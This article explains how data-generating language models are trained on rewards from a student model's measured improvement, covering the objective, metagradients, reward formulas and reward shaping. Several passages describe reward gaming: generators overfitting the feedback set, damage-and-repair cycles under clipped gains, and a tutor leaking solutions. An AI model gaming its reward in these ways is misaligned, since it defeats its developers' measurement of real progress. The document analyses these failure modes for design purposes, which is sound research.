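# Rewarding a data generator by the measured improvement of a student model

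## How a data generator is trained on a student's results

Language models learn from examples: text to imitate, questions with worked answers, tasks with a checker that marks each attempt right or wrong. Experts who can write good examples are slow and expensive, so developers now get many of them from other language models. Such text goes by the name of synthetic data. The model that writes it is the generator, and the model that trains on it is the student. (Papers also call the generator a teacher or proposer, and the student a learner, solver or target model.)

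A student's results can be used to train the data generator. If the student improves on held-out problems after training on the generator's examples, the generator receives a high reward and becomes more likely to write similar examples. In most projects, the generator never changes. Developers write a prompt, filter the output, train the student, and only then find out whether the data was good. "Learning to Teach" (2018) and "Generative Teaching Networks" (2019) used one network's progress to train another before today's language models existed.

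### One round of training

Suppose the generator writes mathematics exercises with answers. The developer sets aside 60 competition problems as a feedback set, and the student gets 12 of them right. The generator then writes four batches of 64 exercises. Four identical copies of the student each train briefly on a different batch, then attempt the same 60 problems. They get 15, 12, 11 and 14 right. Their scores differ from the starting student's by 5.0, 0, −1.7 and 3.3 percentage points, and each batch's reward is the change in score it produced.

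The average gain is 1.7 points. The update makes the generator more likely to write text like the 5.0 and 3.3 batches, because their gains were above average. It makes text like the other two less likely, even though the batch with zero gain did no harm. The developer then discards the trained copies, the generator writes four new batches, and the process repeats. *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves* (Sundaram, Quan and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same loop, with ten training steps per student.

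The student's training is the inner loop and the generator's training is the outer loop. An improvement reward is computed from the student's change on the feedback set, while a proxy reward, such as a difficulty score or another model's rating of the text, does not use that change. The generator receives only one number per batch about the feedback problems and never has to read them, though over hundreds of rounds those numbers add up to a good deal of information.

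### The objective

Thrush, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Data for any Differentiable Target*, write the goal of such a loop in one line:

$$\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{D\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\Phi(A(D))\big]$$

In the objective, D is the dataset that the generator writes. A is the student's whole training procedure, including its starting weights, optimiser and number of steps; it takes in D and returns a trained student. Φ gives the trained student a single score, such as its accuracy on the feedback set. θ stands for the generator's parameters, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, and π<sub>θ</sub> is the generator with those parameters, treated as a probability distribution over texts. Because the generator samples its text at random, the same θ can yield different datasets, so the objective uses the expected value 𝔼, the average score over all the datasets the generator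 might write. If every student starts from the same weights, subtracting the starting score does not change which θ is best.

This is a two-level optimisation because optimising the generator involves training a student, which is itself an optimisation. The generator's parameters θ affect the score Φ only through the data, which changes the trained student that Φ measures. Evaluating a single setting of θ therefore requires training a student.

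*INFUSER* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes the arrangement as a game between a leader and a follower with different aims. The student tries to answer the generator's questions and is marked against the generator's own reference answers, some of which are wrong. The generator earns its reward from the student's accuracy on real questions from the target subject. A student can therefore succeed completely at its own task and learn nothing useful, and only the generator's reward ties the exercises to the target subject.

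Optimizing this objective exactly is infeasible for large models because every change to the generator would require training a student to completion. The result would also show only what a finished student needed, though a half-trained student may need something else. Chen and colleagues instead give the student a single update and use a sample of 800 questions to represent the whole target subject.

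The loop uses those 800 questions only to measure the student's improvement, because real questions with checked answers are scarce. The student might also learn little from training on them directly. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever led to a correct answer, so a student that fails nearly every target question gets almost nothing to learn from. A generator can write easier questions that prepare the student for the target ones.

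### From a score to an update

A language model assigns a probability to every text it could write, so one can compute how to change each parameter to make a given text more probable. A policy gradient update computes these changes for all the texts in a round, scales each by how far the text's reward was above or below the average, and adds them together. The method doesn't require calculating gradients through the process that produced the rewards, so they can come from a training run or a human grader. REINFORCE, RLOO and GRPO are versions of this method that differ mainly in what they compare each reward with. When 64 exercises share one above-average reward, the update makes the useless ones more probable along with the useful ones, and it takes many rounds for these errors to average out. Thrush and colleagues estimate that using one reward per dataset could make the problem thousands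 of times more expensive than ordinary reinforcement learning for language models.

A metagradient measures how the trained model's score changes when something fixed before training changes slightly, whereas an ordinary gradient measures how a model's error changes when one of its parameters does. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) defines it for any continuous setting of a training run, such as the learning rate. The metagradient exists because training is a long sequence of differentiable steps. Words cannot be changed by small amounts, so the usual solution is to give each example a weight. Every exercise starts with weight 1, and the derivative with respect to that weight shows whether the student would have ended up better or worse if the exercise had counted slightly more. One training run yields a separate derivative for every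 exercise. However, Φ must be smooth, so it can be a loss but not a count of right answers, and the calculation has to retrace training from end to beginning. Engstrom and colleagues say that doing this naively takes terabytes of storage even for a toy task in recognising handwritten digits.

Thrush and colleagues use each exercise's metagradient as its reward, then train the generator on those rewards with a policy gradient.

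### Why pay for measured gains

Training students to calculate rewards takes a lot of computing time. *CompassPlay* (2026) reimplements the loop of Sundaram and colleagues, and in its version each update of the generator took 16 short student runs and 17 evaluations. Twenty updates used 109 GPU-hours (hours of work for one graphics processor). A proxy reward takes far less computing time because no student has to be trained to calculate it. Another model can rate each exercise for clarity, or the developer can favour questions that the student gets right about half the time.

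Useful training data is hard to recognise by looking at it. A question's difficulty, for example, is an unreliable guide. Chen and colleagues point out that a question may look hard because its wording is ambiguous or its reference answer is wrong, and training on such questions may not help the student model.

*Evaluating Language Models as Synthetic Data Generators* (Kim, Suk and colleagues, 2024) uses a benchmark called AgoraBench to test the assumption that the best problem solver writes the best exercises. Six models each wrote 10,000 examples in each of nine settings, using the same prompts and seed data. The settings combined three subjects (mathematics, code and instruction following) with three tasks: writing new question–answer pairs, answering given questions, and improving existing pairs. A fresh copy of the same student, Meta's small open model Llama-3.1-8B, was then trained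 on each dataset. AgoraBench does not update the generators, so it has an inner loop but no outer loop.

The measure is performance gap recovered, or PGR:

$$\text{PGR}=100\times\frac{\text{trained student}-\text{base student}}{\text{reference model}-\text{base student}}$$

Each term is a score on the benchmark for that subject. The base student is Llama-3.1-8B before any training, with a few worked examples in its prompt because it cannot manage the tasks without them. The reference model is Meta's instruction-tuned version of the same base, which Meta trained on more than ten million examples. A PGR of 50 means that training on 10,000 generated examples produced half the improvement that Meta's training did. A PGR above 100 means that the student scored higher than Meta's version, and a negative PGR means that training on the data lowered the student's score.

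| Generator | Own benchmark average | PGR, new pairs | PGR, answers only | PGR, improved pairs | PGR, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80.9 | 46.8 | 35.2 | 6.7 | 29.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 80.5 | 24.1 | 28.8 | 17.9 | 23.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 75.4 | 25.3 | 26.9 | 5.5 | 19.2 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 75.0 | 10.1 | 24.0 | −0.2 | 11.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 69.6 | 24.9 | 21.5 | −4.1 | 14.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50.2 | 22.8 | 19.4 | 5.6 | 15.9 |

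Within the Llama family the order is reversed, with the largest model solving the most problems and writing the least useful data. In writing new coding exercises, the 8B model's data recovered 55.7% of the gap, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's recovered 23.4%. But GPT-4o came first in both solving and writing, and the correlation across the six overall figures is positive, at about 0.5, though six points are too few to distinguish that from chance. Kim and colleagues also compared all 54 individual scores, and each of their regressions either explained less than a tenth of the variation or failed to reach statistical significance.

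They then tried to predict the gains from the data itself, using judges' ratings of the answers, the difficulty and diversity of the questions, and how unlikely the answers were under the base student model. Together, these measurements explained about a third of the variation in PGR (R² = 0.325). The paper's higher figure of 93.4% describes how well five summary components capture the measurements, not how well they predict a student's gains.

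AgoraBench used one student and generators from 2024, but newer generators show the same mismatch between their own scores and their students' scores. In *Learning to Learn from Context*, Wu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) had three current models answer questions that can be answered only by reading a long document supplied with them. They then trained a separate copy of the same student on each model's answers. On CL-bench, a test of this skill, the student scored 13.7% before training. Kimi-K3, the strongest generator at 27.0%, produced the weakest student, at 19.7%. Qwen3.8-2.4T scored 23.9% and produced the best student, at 22.8%. GLM-5.2 scored 20.9% and its student scored 19.8%, practically level with Kimi-K3's student.

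Wu and colleagues offer the plausible explanation that each student picked up the length of its generator's reasoning. Kimi-K3 does well with brief reasoning, using a median of 3,764 tokens (the word fragments that models process) against 7,850 for Qwen3.8-2.4T. Its student reasoned almost as briefly, but its answers suffered for it. In one test, the instructions told the model to play a grumpy neighbour who deflects personal questions. The student trained on Kimi-K3's answers reasoned for 155 tokens and missed the rule about personal questions, while the one trained on Qwen's reasoned for 408, went through the rules one at a time, and noticed it.

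A generator's strength is a poor basis for its reward, because stronger models are only sometimes better teachers. *OpenThoughts* (2025) found that answers from QwQ-32B trained better students than answers from DeepSeek-R1, even though DeepSeek-R1 was the better solver on average. In *CoT-Evo* (2025), however, the two most powerful generators, including DeepSeek-R1, produced the best students on most scientific tasks. *Ministral 3* (2026) reports both outcomes in a single project, where the weaker of two models was the better source for pretraining and a stronger one was better later on.

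Proxies that take little compute can sometimes predict how well data will train a student. Necula, Gvadzabia and Serrano (2026), in *"High-Quality" Data for Early-Stage Instruction Tuning*, sorted training examples by four simple measures and trained separate models on the low, middle and high thirds. Closeness in meaning between question and answer seemed to be a good guide on one dataset, but on another the middle third did best. The best predictor was the length of the answer divided by the length of the prompt, which held up across two models and two datasets, with one random seed for each run. Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenThoughts-Agent*, tested ways of choosing and modifying tasks for software agents. Having a model rewrite tasks to be harder brought no reliable gain, while keeping the tasks on which GPT-5 wrote its longest responses added about three points. Both teams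 learned which proxy to trust by training students on the data. Necula and colleagues trained 48 models for their main comparison, and each run of 10,000 examples in the agent project took 160 GPU-hours.

### Writing new examples and weighting old ones

Researchers can also use measured gains to choose among existing examples. In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) started with about 155,000 records, each showing which of two chatbot answers a person preferred. They used metagradients to learn how much weight to give each record, with a small, trusted set of preferences in science, mathematics and coding as the target. The resulting model had a loss of 0.578 on unseen questions of that kind, about 15% lower than a model trained with equal weights. The best method that scored records and discarded the low scorers reached a loss of 0.619.

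An improvement reward shares their premise that an example is worth what it does to the trained model. But a weight can only change how much an existing example counts. If the collection has no exercise at the level the student needs, reweighting can't supply one, but a generator might. A generator can also produce stranger results, because it isn't limited to an existing collection. Thrush and colleagues trained one to paraphrase Wikipedia articles so that GPT-2, a small older language model, ended up with the pattern of a QR code in its parameters after training on the paraphrases. They prompted the generator only to paraphrase. A method that can do this can also achieve a high score in ways nobody intended.

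### What is wanted and what is measured

A developer wants data that improves any student on new problems over a full course of training, but the loop measures only how much one student improves on one feedback set in a short run. Each of these three differences lets a generator earn high rewards for poor data.

A generator rewarded for the gains of a single student can drift towards data that helps that student but does little for one that took no part in the generator's training. Even without such optimisation, the usefulness of data varies a good deal between students. In *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026), worked solutions from the powerful DeepSeek-R1 often did little for a student with 3 billion parameters, while a small generator's solutions could be just as ineffective for a student with 14 billion. Training a generator to help one student could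 widen such differences. There is also some evidence against this concern, since the weights that Driss and colleagues learned with a small model carried over to substantially larger ones.

Measuring improvement over a short training run favours repetition and easy material. In ten training steps, 64 near-copies of one good exercise may raise the score as much as 64 different exercises would, and simple questions that drill the expected answer format may raise it faster than either. Over a full course of training, the student soon has nothing more to learn from the copies or the simple questions. Driss and colleagues found that their method did significantly worse when they differentiated through only a few steps of training at a time. Later training can also shrink an early advantage. When Wu and colleagues followed the imitation stage with reinforcement learning, the student that had started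 from GLM-5.2's answers rose from 19.8% to 24.5% on CL-bench, and the one that had started from Qwen3.8-2.4T's rose from 22.8% to 24.6%. A reward based on the first stage would have favoured Qwen's answers by three points, although the final gap on that test was only 0.1 points. On a companion test built from everyday situations, Qwen's student still led by 13.8% to 9.1%.

When the reward always comes from the same feedback set, the generator can overfit to the topics and phrasing in that set, or even to its particular answers. The student's score then rises without a matching gain in skill, so the reward alone cannot show whether the student is learning the subject. Chen and colleagues drew their 800 feedback questions from SuperGPQA, a large benchmark that they also used for evaluation, so they had to check whether the questions had leaked into the results. They report that little had.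 A stronger safeguard is a separate test set whose problems are never used to compute rewards, choose settings or decide which version of the model to keep. Sundaram and colleagues hold back half of their hard problems for this purpose.

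## Defining the improvement to reward

The most obvious way to measure improvement is to subtract the student's accuracy before training from its accuracy afterward. A designer could also reward the final accuracy alone, the share of the student's original errors that training removed, the speed at which the student reached a target score, or the fall in its loss. These measures can rank two generators differently, and some can reward a generator even when the student has not improved.

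### Accuracy, gain and headroom

Let pre be the student's accuracy on the feedback set before training and post its accuracy afterwards, each between 0 and 1. The gain is post − pre. The student's headroom is 1 − pre, the share of problems it still gets wrong, and dividing the gain by the headroom gives the headroom-normalised gain:

$$g=\frac{\text{post}-\text{pre}}{1-\text{pre}}=1-\frac{1-\text{post}}{1-\text{pre}}$$

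The right-hand form shows that g is the fraction of the student's errors that training removed. Suppose one generator's data takes a weak student from 20% to 30% accuracy, while another's takes a strong student from 80% to 88%.

| Measure | Weak student, 20% to 30% | Strong student, 80% to 88% | Higher reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy | 30% | 88% | Strong |
| Gain | 10 points | 8 points | Weak |
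| Gain divided by headroom | 0.125 | 0.40 | Strong |
| Reaching 85% | Never | During training | Strong |

The weak student's errors fell from 80 in 100 to 70, a reduction of one eighth. The strong student's fell from 20 to 12, a reduction of two fifths. These figures alone don't determine which generator should get the larger reward. The strong student's eight-point gain may have been much harder to produce than the weak student's ten-point gain. But rewarding final accuracy would mostly reward a generator for how good its student was to begin with.

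When every dataset goes to an identical copy of one student, neither subtracting the starting score nor dividing by the headroom changes the ranking of the datasets. In *Sherpa*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a tutor on the accuracy gains of language-model students. They note that subtracting the starting accuracy did not change the tutor's training objective. The students' parameters stayed fixed, so they learned only from the conversation in their context. Training the tutor on this reward raised the students' average accuracy after a lesson from 48.6% to 69.0%.

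The update rule can also cancel the difference between formulas. The usual form of GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If the whole group started from the same score, this normalization cancels both the subtraction of pre and the division by headroom. The formula matters more when a generator produces data for several students at once, or for one student that keeps improving.

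Headroom-normalised gain comes from physics teaching, where Richard Hake used it in 1998 to compare introductory mechanics courses whose students had started at different levels. When scores fall, it penalises the same drop more heavily if the student started higher. A drop from 20% to 10% gives −0.125, but a drop from 90% to 80% gives −1. *From Intuition to Understanding* (2025) points out that the value is negative infinity for a student who began with a perfect score and then slipped. A higher starting score also amplifies noise. On a feedback set of 60 problems, one lucky answer adds 0.02 to the gain of a student that started at 20% and 0.17 to the gain of one that started at 90%.

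Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026), in *The Assistance Dilemma*, use the normalised gain as the reward for another conversational tutor, but divide by headroom only when the score rises and leave losses unscaled. They estimate the student's starting accuracy from 16 attempts made before any lesson, so the tutor can't inflate its gains by confusing the student first. After the lesson, the student makes 16 attempts at a variant of the problem and sees only its own side of the conversation.

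When Macina and colleagues trained a tutor without a check against giving away the solution, it gave the solution away in 61% of its conversations, and its students gained as much as they did with the check. A reward for improvement has no effect on behaviour that leaves the measured improvement unchanged, so they had to add the check separately.

### Loss and speed

A student's loss on a question is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the reference answer. If that probability rises from 2% to 10% on a yes-or-no question, the student still answers wrongly, so its accuracy stays the same, but its loss falls by 1.61. If the probability rises from 45% to 55%, the answer changes from wrong to right, but the loss falls by only 0.20. A reward based on loss would be eight times as large for the first change as for the second, while a reward based on accuracy would be zero for the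 first.

Loss can show progress on problems that the student can't yet solve, whereas accuracy on 60 problems changes only in steps of 1.7 percentage points. Loss is also smooth, which metagradients require. But the loss on a written solution covers every word, so a student can lower it by learning the phrasing of the reference solutions without solving any more problems.

A designer who wants to reduce the amount of training can reward speed instead, by setting a target accuracy and counting the updates the student needs to reach it. If the target is too low, almost any data will do, and if it's too high, no student reaches it and every dataset gets the same reward. The reward also doesn't reflect any changes in the student after it reaches the target.

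### Learning to Teach

The reinforcement learning version of the loop goes back to *Learning to Teach* (Fan, Tian and colleagues, 2018), which rewarded the teacher for how quickly the student learned. The teacher was a small network that chose among existing examples and wrote none of its own. In the paper's general scheme, a teacher could also choose the student's loss function or the type of model to train, but the experiments covered only the choice of data.

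Training examples arrived in random mini-batches, the small groups of examples a network uses for each update. The teacher decided whether to keep or drop each example. The student updated only after collecting a full batch of kept examples, so the teacher could not make learning look faster or slower just by changing how often the student updated.

The teacher based each decision on three kinds of information:

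- The example itself: its correct label and, for text, its length.
- The student's progress: the number of updates so far, its average training loss and its best validation loss.
- The student's response to the example: the probability it gave each class, its loss, and the margin by which it favoured the correct class over the strongest alternative. The loss and margin entered as ranks within the mini-batch.

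That came to 25 numbers per example for the image tasks and 10 for the text task. The teacher used one hidden layer of 12 units to turn them into a probability of keeping the example. Its initial settings made it keep most examples, so early students would have enough data.

At the end of each student's training the teacher received one reward:

$$r=-\log\left(\frac{i_\tau}{T'}\right)$$

Here τ is the target accuracy on held-out examples, i<sub>τ</sub> is the number of the first mini-batch after which the student exceeded it, and T′ is a fixed maximum. If T′ is 10,000, a student that exceeds τ after 5,000 mini-batches gives its teacher a reward of 0.69, and one that does so after 2,500 gives 1.39. Each halving of the number of mini-batches adds 0.69. Fan and colleagues updated the teacher with REINFORCE, comparing each reward with a running average of the rewards from earlier students. In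 their handwritten-digit task, the teacher had largely settled after about 50 students.

The experiments covered three tasks with three kinds of network: handwritten digits (MNIST), small colour photographs (CIFAR-10) and positive or negative film reviews (IMDB). The teacher was trained on half of each training set, with 5% of that half set aside to measure the reward. It then stayed fixed while it chose data for a fresh student from the other half. On the digits, the student reached 96% accuracy with roughly 45% of the examples that an untaught student needed. The corresponding figures were about 50% for the photographs and 75% for the reviews. The teacher also beat random dropping at the same rate and self-paced learning, a fixed rule that starts with easy examples and gradually admits harder ones.

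The teacher learned opposite strategies for images and text. With images, it kept the hard examples and dropped more of the easy ones as training went on. With film reviews, it moved from easy examples to hard ones. No fixed rule about difficulty would have suited both. The teacher's decisions also depended on information about the student. Without the features describing the student's progress, or without those describing its response to each example, training went no faster than with no teacher. Removing the labels slowed training much less.

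Fan and colleagues then tested trained teachers on students of a different design. A teacher trained with a 32-layer image network sped up the training of a 110-layer one. A teacher trained with a simple network on handwritten digits also sped up the training of a 32-layer network on photographs, and the reverse transfer worked too. This is partly because the teacher's inputs, such as loss rank and margin, mean much the same for any classifier. A generator that writes text, by contrast, can come to depend on one student's particular gaps.

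For the film reviews, Fan and colleagues also tried rewarding final accuracy instead of speed. The reward was held-out accuracy after 15 passes through the data, and they used the resulting teacher to train a student until it stopped improving. Test accuracy rose from 88.54% to 89.46%, compared with 88.80% for self-paced learning. This gain was under one point, whereas the speed reward had greatly reduced the amount of data needed.

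### Reinforcement Teaching

A single reward per student provides little information about which of the teacher's thousands of decisions helped. *Reinforcement Teaching* (Lewandowski, Muslimani et al., 2022) gives the teacher feedback after every action. It treats the student's training as a sequence of states, each consisting of the student's full set of parameters, and the learning algorithm determines the next state. The teacher's action changes one part of this process, such as the next practice task or the size of the next update.

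The student's parameters are a poor input for the teacher in practice, although in principle they contain everything it needs. Even a small student in these experiments had 19,000 parameters, and their arrangement differs from one network design to another. Lewandowski and colleagues instead run a sample of inputs through the student and record its outputs. A small network encodes each input–output pair and pools the results into one short description that does not depend on the order of the pairs. Because this describes the student by its behaviour, the same teacher can work with students of different designs.

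The basic reward is −1 for every step on which the student is still below the target performance. To this they add learning progress, the change in the student's performance since the previous step:

$$r_t=-1+m(\theta_{t+1})-m(\theta_t)$$

In this formula, m is the performance measure and θ<sub>t</sub> are the student's parameters at step t. Until the student reaches the target, the −1 is the same whatever the teacher does. But the added term shows immediately whether an action helped or hurt.

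In one set of experiments, the teacher chose starting positions or goals for students that were themselves trained by reinforcement learning. The table gives the area under the student's learning curve on the target task. This area is larger when the student learns early and well. Each figure is the average of ten runs.

| Teacher's reward | Four Rooms (a grid maze) | Fetch Reach (a simulated robot arm) |
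|---|---|---|
| Time to target plus learning progress | 26.5 | 34.6 |
| Time to target alone | 20.3 | 16.5 |
| Reward of Fan and colleagues | 23.6 | 14.2 |

All differences from the top row were statistically significant except the one for Fan and colleagues' reward in the maze. The way the student was described to the teacher also affected the scores. Teachers that read the student's raw parameters scored 2.1 in the maze and 13.9 with the robot arm.

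In another set of experiments, the teacher adjusted the step size of Adam, a standard optimiser. It was trained on artificial classification problems and then used to train students on real images. It beat the best constant step size on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, including with a type of network absent from its training. Its training did not transfer to CIFAR-10, where the constant step size did better.

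### Adding up gains over many rounds

Suppose one student continues from round to round and the generator receives the gain after each. If m<sub>t</sub> is the student's score after round t, every intermediate score appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and the total telescopes:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}(m_{t+1}-m_t)=m_T-m_0$$

A student that goes from 40% to 30% and then to 50% earns the generator −10 and then +20, a total of 10 points. A student that goes straight from 40% to 50% also earns 10. The total depends only on the first and last scores, so the generator gains nothing extra by lowering the student's score and then raising it again. But a temporary drop can be worthwhile if it leads to a higher final score. Scores of 40, 30 and 60 earn 20, while scores of 40, 45 and 50 earn 10. This matters when learning a better method makes the student perform worse for a while.

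Replacing negative gains with zero, so that a bad batch earns nothing instead of a penalty, would let a generator earn reward by damaging the student and then repairing it. The generator would earn 20 if the student's score went from 40 to 30 to 50, but only 10 if it went straight from 40 to 50. It could repeat this cycle, for example by alternating between exercises that teach the wrong answer format and exercises that teach the right one.

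Clipping negative gains to zero also rewards chance variation in test scores. If a student never changes and has a 20% chance of solving each of 60 problems, its measured score has a standard deviation of about 5 points. Its gains average zero without clipping, but about 2.9 points a round with it. The generator would earn even more for data that makes the student's performance more erratic.

Reinforcement learning researchers had the same problem with reward shaping, which adds small rewards to guide an agent towards a distant goal. In the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) quotes an early project in which a program learned to ride a simulated bicycle. It received a reward for driving towards the goal and no penalty for driving away, and it learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

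Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved which added rewards are safe. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and the added reward for moving from s to s′ is

$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

where γ is the discount factor, a number no greater than 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Adding F to the original reward leaves the best policies unchanged. Ng and colleagues also showed that any other kind of added reward can make a worse policy look best, unless the designer knows more about the task. If Φ is the student's accuracy and γ is 1, F is exactly the unclipped gain.

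In *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) trained agents to cross two small mazes, using closeness to the goal as the potential. They tested a clipped bonus, which counts only rises in the potential. Over any closed loop, this bonus equals half the total of the rises and falls, so every lap adds reward. None of the 20 runs with the clipped bonus learned the task, and the agents went round in loops in almost every test episode. By comparison, 19 of 20 runs learned the task with no bonus, and 17 did with the unclipped bonus. The exploit may take longer to appear with a data generator, which would have to discover data that damages and repairs a student, whereas the agents only had to step back and forth.

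The theorem applies less directly to a generator than it may seem, because it concerns a bonus added to some other reward. For training runs of finite length, it also requires the final state to have zero potential, as *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) notes. If the improvement were the only reward, this condition would make the rewards sum to −m<sub>0</sub> whatever the generator did. The final score has to stay in the sum because it is what the designer wants.

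Lewandowski and colleagues also use a reward of −1 per step, and they cite the theorem to argue that adding learning progress leaves the best teaching policy unchanged. Their formula doesn't set the final potential to zero, so it adds a preference for higher final scores. This preference is slight when performance is an accuracy between 0 and 1, because without discounting the progress terms add up to at most 1, the size of the penalty for one step.

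Headroom-normalised gains do not telescope. Under the formula of Macina and colleagues, a rise from 50% to 80% earns 0.6 and the fall back to 50% subtracts 0.3, so a tutor could gain 0.3 per cycle from a student that persists across conversations. Their own tutor can't exploit this, because its student is frozen and each conversation is measured only once. Lewandowski and colleagues suggest a potential based on the logarithm of the error rate, which also gives more weight to progress at high accuracy. This potential does telescope, and it rises with accuracy when written as −log(1 − m). A rise from 20% to 30% then earns 0.13 and one from 80% to 88% earns 0.51, and falling back subtracts the same amount.

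Changing the feedback set between rounds can also stop the measured gains from adding up to the student's total improvement. Suppose the designer measures gains on algebra in odd rounds and on geometry in even rounds. The generator's data could improve the student's algebra while its geometry gets worse, then do the reverse in the next round, and every round would show a gain. Scoring both subjects in every round would reveal the losses.

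### Resetting the student or raising its baseline

Many designs restore the student to its starting weights before every round, which prevents cycles where a generator damages the student in one round and repairs it in the next. Even with this reset, clipping discards information. In the earlier example of four batches of mathematics exercises, clipping would give the harmful batch the same reward as the batch that had no effect.

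Resetting the student also has a drawback, because the generator learns only to help a beginner. Its rewards may stay high for hundreds of rounds while it writes much the same introductory exercises, and the sum of those gains would not be the improvement of any actual student. A developer who wants a full course of material has to let the student keep its training from one round to the next.

One option is to keep a trained copy of the student and measure the next round's gains from its higher score. Sundaram and colleagues do this only once recent gains are large enough. Equally good teaching then tends to earn less, because the student has already made the easiest improvements. A batch that lifts the student from 20% to 25% earns 5 points, while a later one that lifts it from 50% to 53% earns 3. If the generator's update compares each reward with a running average from earlier rounds,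 as in *Learning to Teach*, the later batch looks poor. Comparing it only with other batches given to the same version of the student removes this problem. Dividing each gain by the student's remaining distance from 100% also helps in this case, since the rewards become 0.0625 (5/80) and 0.06 (3/50).

Raising the baseline brings back some of the problem with luck. If the developer keeps the best of four copies, its score is probably a little too high, because the top copy is often one that made lucky guesses. Suppose it scored 15 out of 60 but would average 13. If the developer retests it before the next round and uses the new score as the baseline, the generator can be rewarded twice for the same two problems. Carrying the old score forward prevents this, but every batch in the next round then starts two problems behind. This does no harm when the update compares those batches only with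 one another.

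## Differentiating through the student's training

Comparing scores shows which of a generator's batches worked best, but not how to improve any of them. Calculus can supply that information if every step from the generator to the feedback score is smooth. The generator's parameters θ determine an example x, training on x changes the student's weights w, and the weights determine the loss L on the feedback set. The chain rule multiplies the derivatives of these steps:

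$$\frac{dL}{d\theta}=\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}\cdot\frac{\partial w}{\partial x}\cdot\frac{\partial x}{\partial\theta}$$

The result shows, for each of the generator's parameters, whether a slightly higher value would have raised or lowered the student's loss. A single student run is then enough to update every parameter in the direction that lowers this loss, with no second batch for comparison.

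### One step by hand

Take a student with a single weight w, which answers any question u with w × u. The correct answer is always 3u, and the student starts at w = 1. The generator writes one practice point, the question a = 2 with the answer b = 5. (The correct answer would be 6.) The student's loss on this point is ½(wa − b)², and it takes one step of gradient descent with learning rate η = 0.1:

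$$w_1=w_0-\eta\,a\,(w_0a-b)=1-0.1\times2\times(2-5)=1.6$$

The feedback set holds one question, u = 1, with the answer 3. The loss on it is ½(w₁ − 3)², which the step has reduced from 2 to 0.98. The derivatives of that loss with respect to the two numbers in the practice point are

$$\frac{dL}{db}=(w_1-3)\,\eta a=-0.28,\qquad \frac{dL}{da}=-(w_1-3)\,\eta\,(2w_0a-b)=-0.14$$

Both derivatives are negative, so a slightly larger question or answer would have lowered the loss, and the same small increase would have lowered it twice as much if made to the answer. If the generator computes its answer as b = θa, with θ = 2.5, then b rises by 2 for each unit of θ and dL/dθ is −0.56. The update raises θ towards the correct value of 3. With b = 6, the loss would have been 0.72, a fall of 0.26, compared with the 0.28 predicted from the derivative.

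But the derivative keeps favouring larger answers beyond 6. With a fixed at 2, the feedback loss reaches zero at b = 12, twice the correct answer, because the exaggeration makes up for the student taking only one small step. Differentiating through training finds good data only for the training run that the developer differentiated. A student that kept training on this point would settle at w = 6, with a feedback loss of 4.5, more than double its starting loss. A student that started at 0 instead of 1 would reach w = 2.4 after one step, instead of 3.

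### Longer runs

When the student takes T steps, an example used at step j affects the weights directly at that step and then indirectly through every later one. For plain gradient descent the effect on the final weights is

$$\frac{dw_T}{dx_j}=(I-\eta H_{T-1})\cdots(I-\eta H_{j+1})\cdot\frac{\partial w_{j+1}}{\partial x_j}$$

Here H<sub>t</sub> is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss at step t, and I is the identity matrix. The generator's gradient is the sum of these effects over all the examples.

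In the one-weight student, H is always a² = 4, so each later step multiplies the effect of an earlier change by 1 − 0.1 × 4 = 0.6. After ten more steps, only 0.6% of the effect remains. With a learning rate of 0.6, the factor would be −1.4, and the effect would grow 29-fold in ten steps and 20-million-fold in fifty, changing sign at each step. The student's training would also diverge, so the problem would be easy to notice. It is harder to notice in a neural network, whose loss can curve downwards in some directions, making the factor exceed 1 at any learning rate. Training can then end at a fairly low loss even though the derivative is enormous.

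Maclaurin, Duvenaud and Adams (2015), in *Gradient-based Hyperparameter Optimization through Reversible Learning*, showed the problem in a small network trained for 50 steps. At high learning rates, the final loss varied so erratically that its derivative did not predict the effect of a usefully large change in the learning rate. They started with small learning rates and stopped once the metagradient began to grow.

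The other obstacle is memory. Each H<sub>t</sub> depends on the student's weights at step t, so the backward calculation needs a copy of the weights from every step. *Forward and Reverse Gradient-Based Hyperparameter Optimization* (Franceschi, Donini and colleagues, 2017) compares this method with carrying the derivatives forward as training proceeds. The forward method needs no stored history, but its computation grows with the number of quantities being adjusted, so it is practical for a handful of learning rates but not for a generator with millions of parameters.

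Maclaurin and colleagues avoided storing the training history by running training backwards. In exact arithmetic, one can reverse gradient descent with momentum, recovering earlier weights from later ones. On a computer, each step shrinks the velocity carried over from the previous step, and rounding the result loses a little information. They stored only the lost digits, which took a two-hundredth of the memory at a typical momentum setting of 0.9.

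### From ten images to a generator

Maclaurin and colleagues used this method to create a training set from scratch. They started with ten blank images labelled 0 to 9 and adjusted every pixel by following the metagradient of a network's loss on 10,000 real handwritten digits. This was a demonstration, and they reported no accuracy for it.

Wang, Torralba and colleagues named the idea in *Dataset Distillation* (2018) and produced its first substantial results. They asked how few synthetic images could replace the 60,000 in MNIST. In the basic version, the student takes a single step on the synthetic images, as in the worked example, and the metagradient adjusts both the pixels and the learning rate. When the network always started from the same weights, ten images trained it to 94% accuracy, compared with 99% for the full dataset. These images often looked like noise because they had to compensate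 for the peculiarities of those starting weights.

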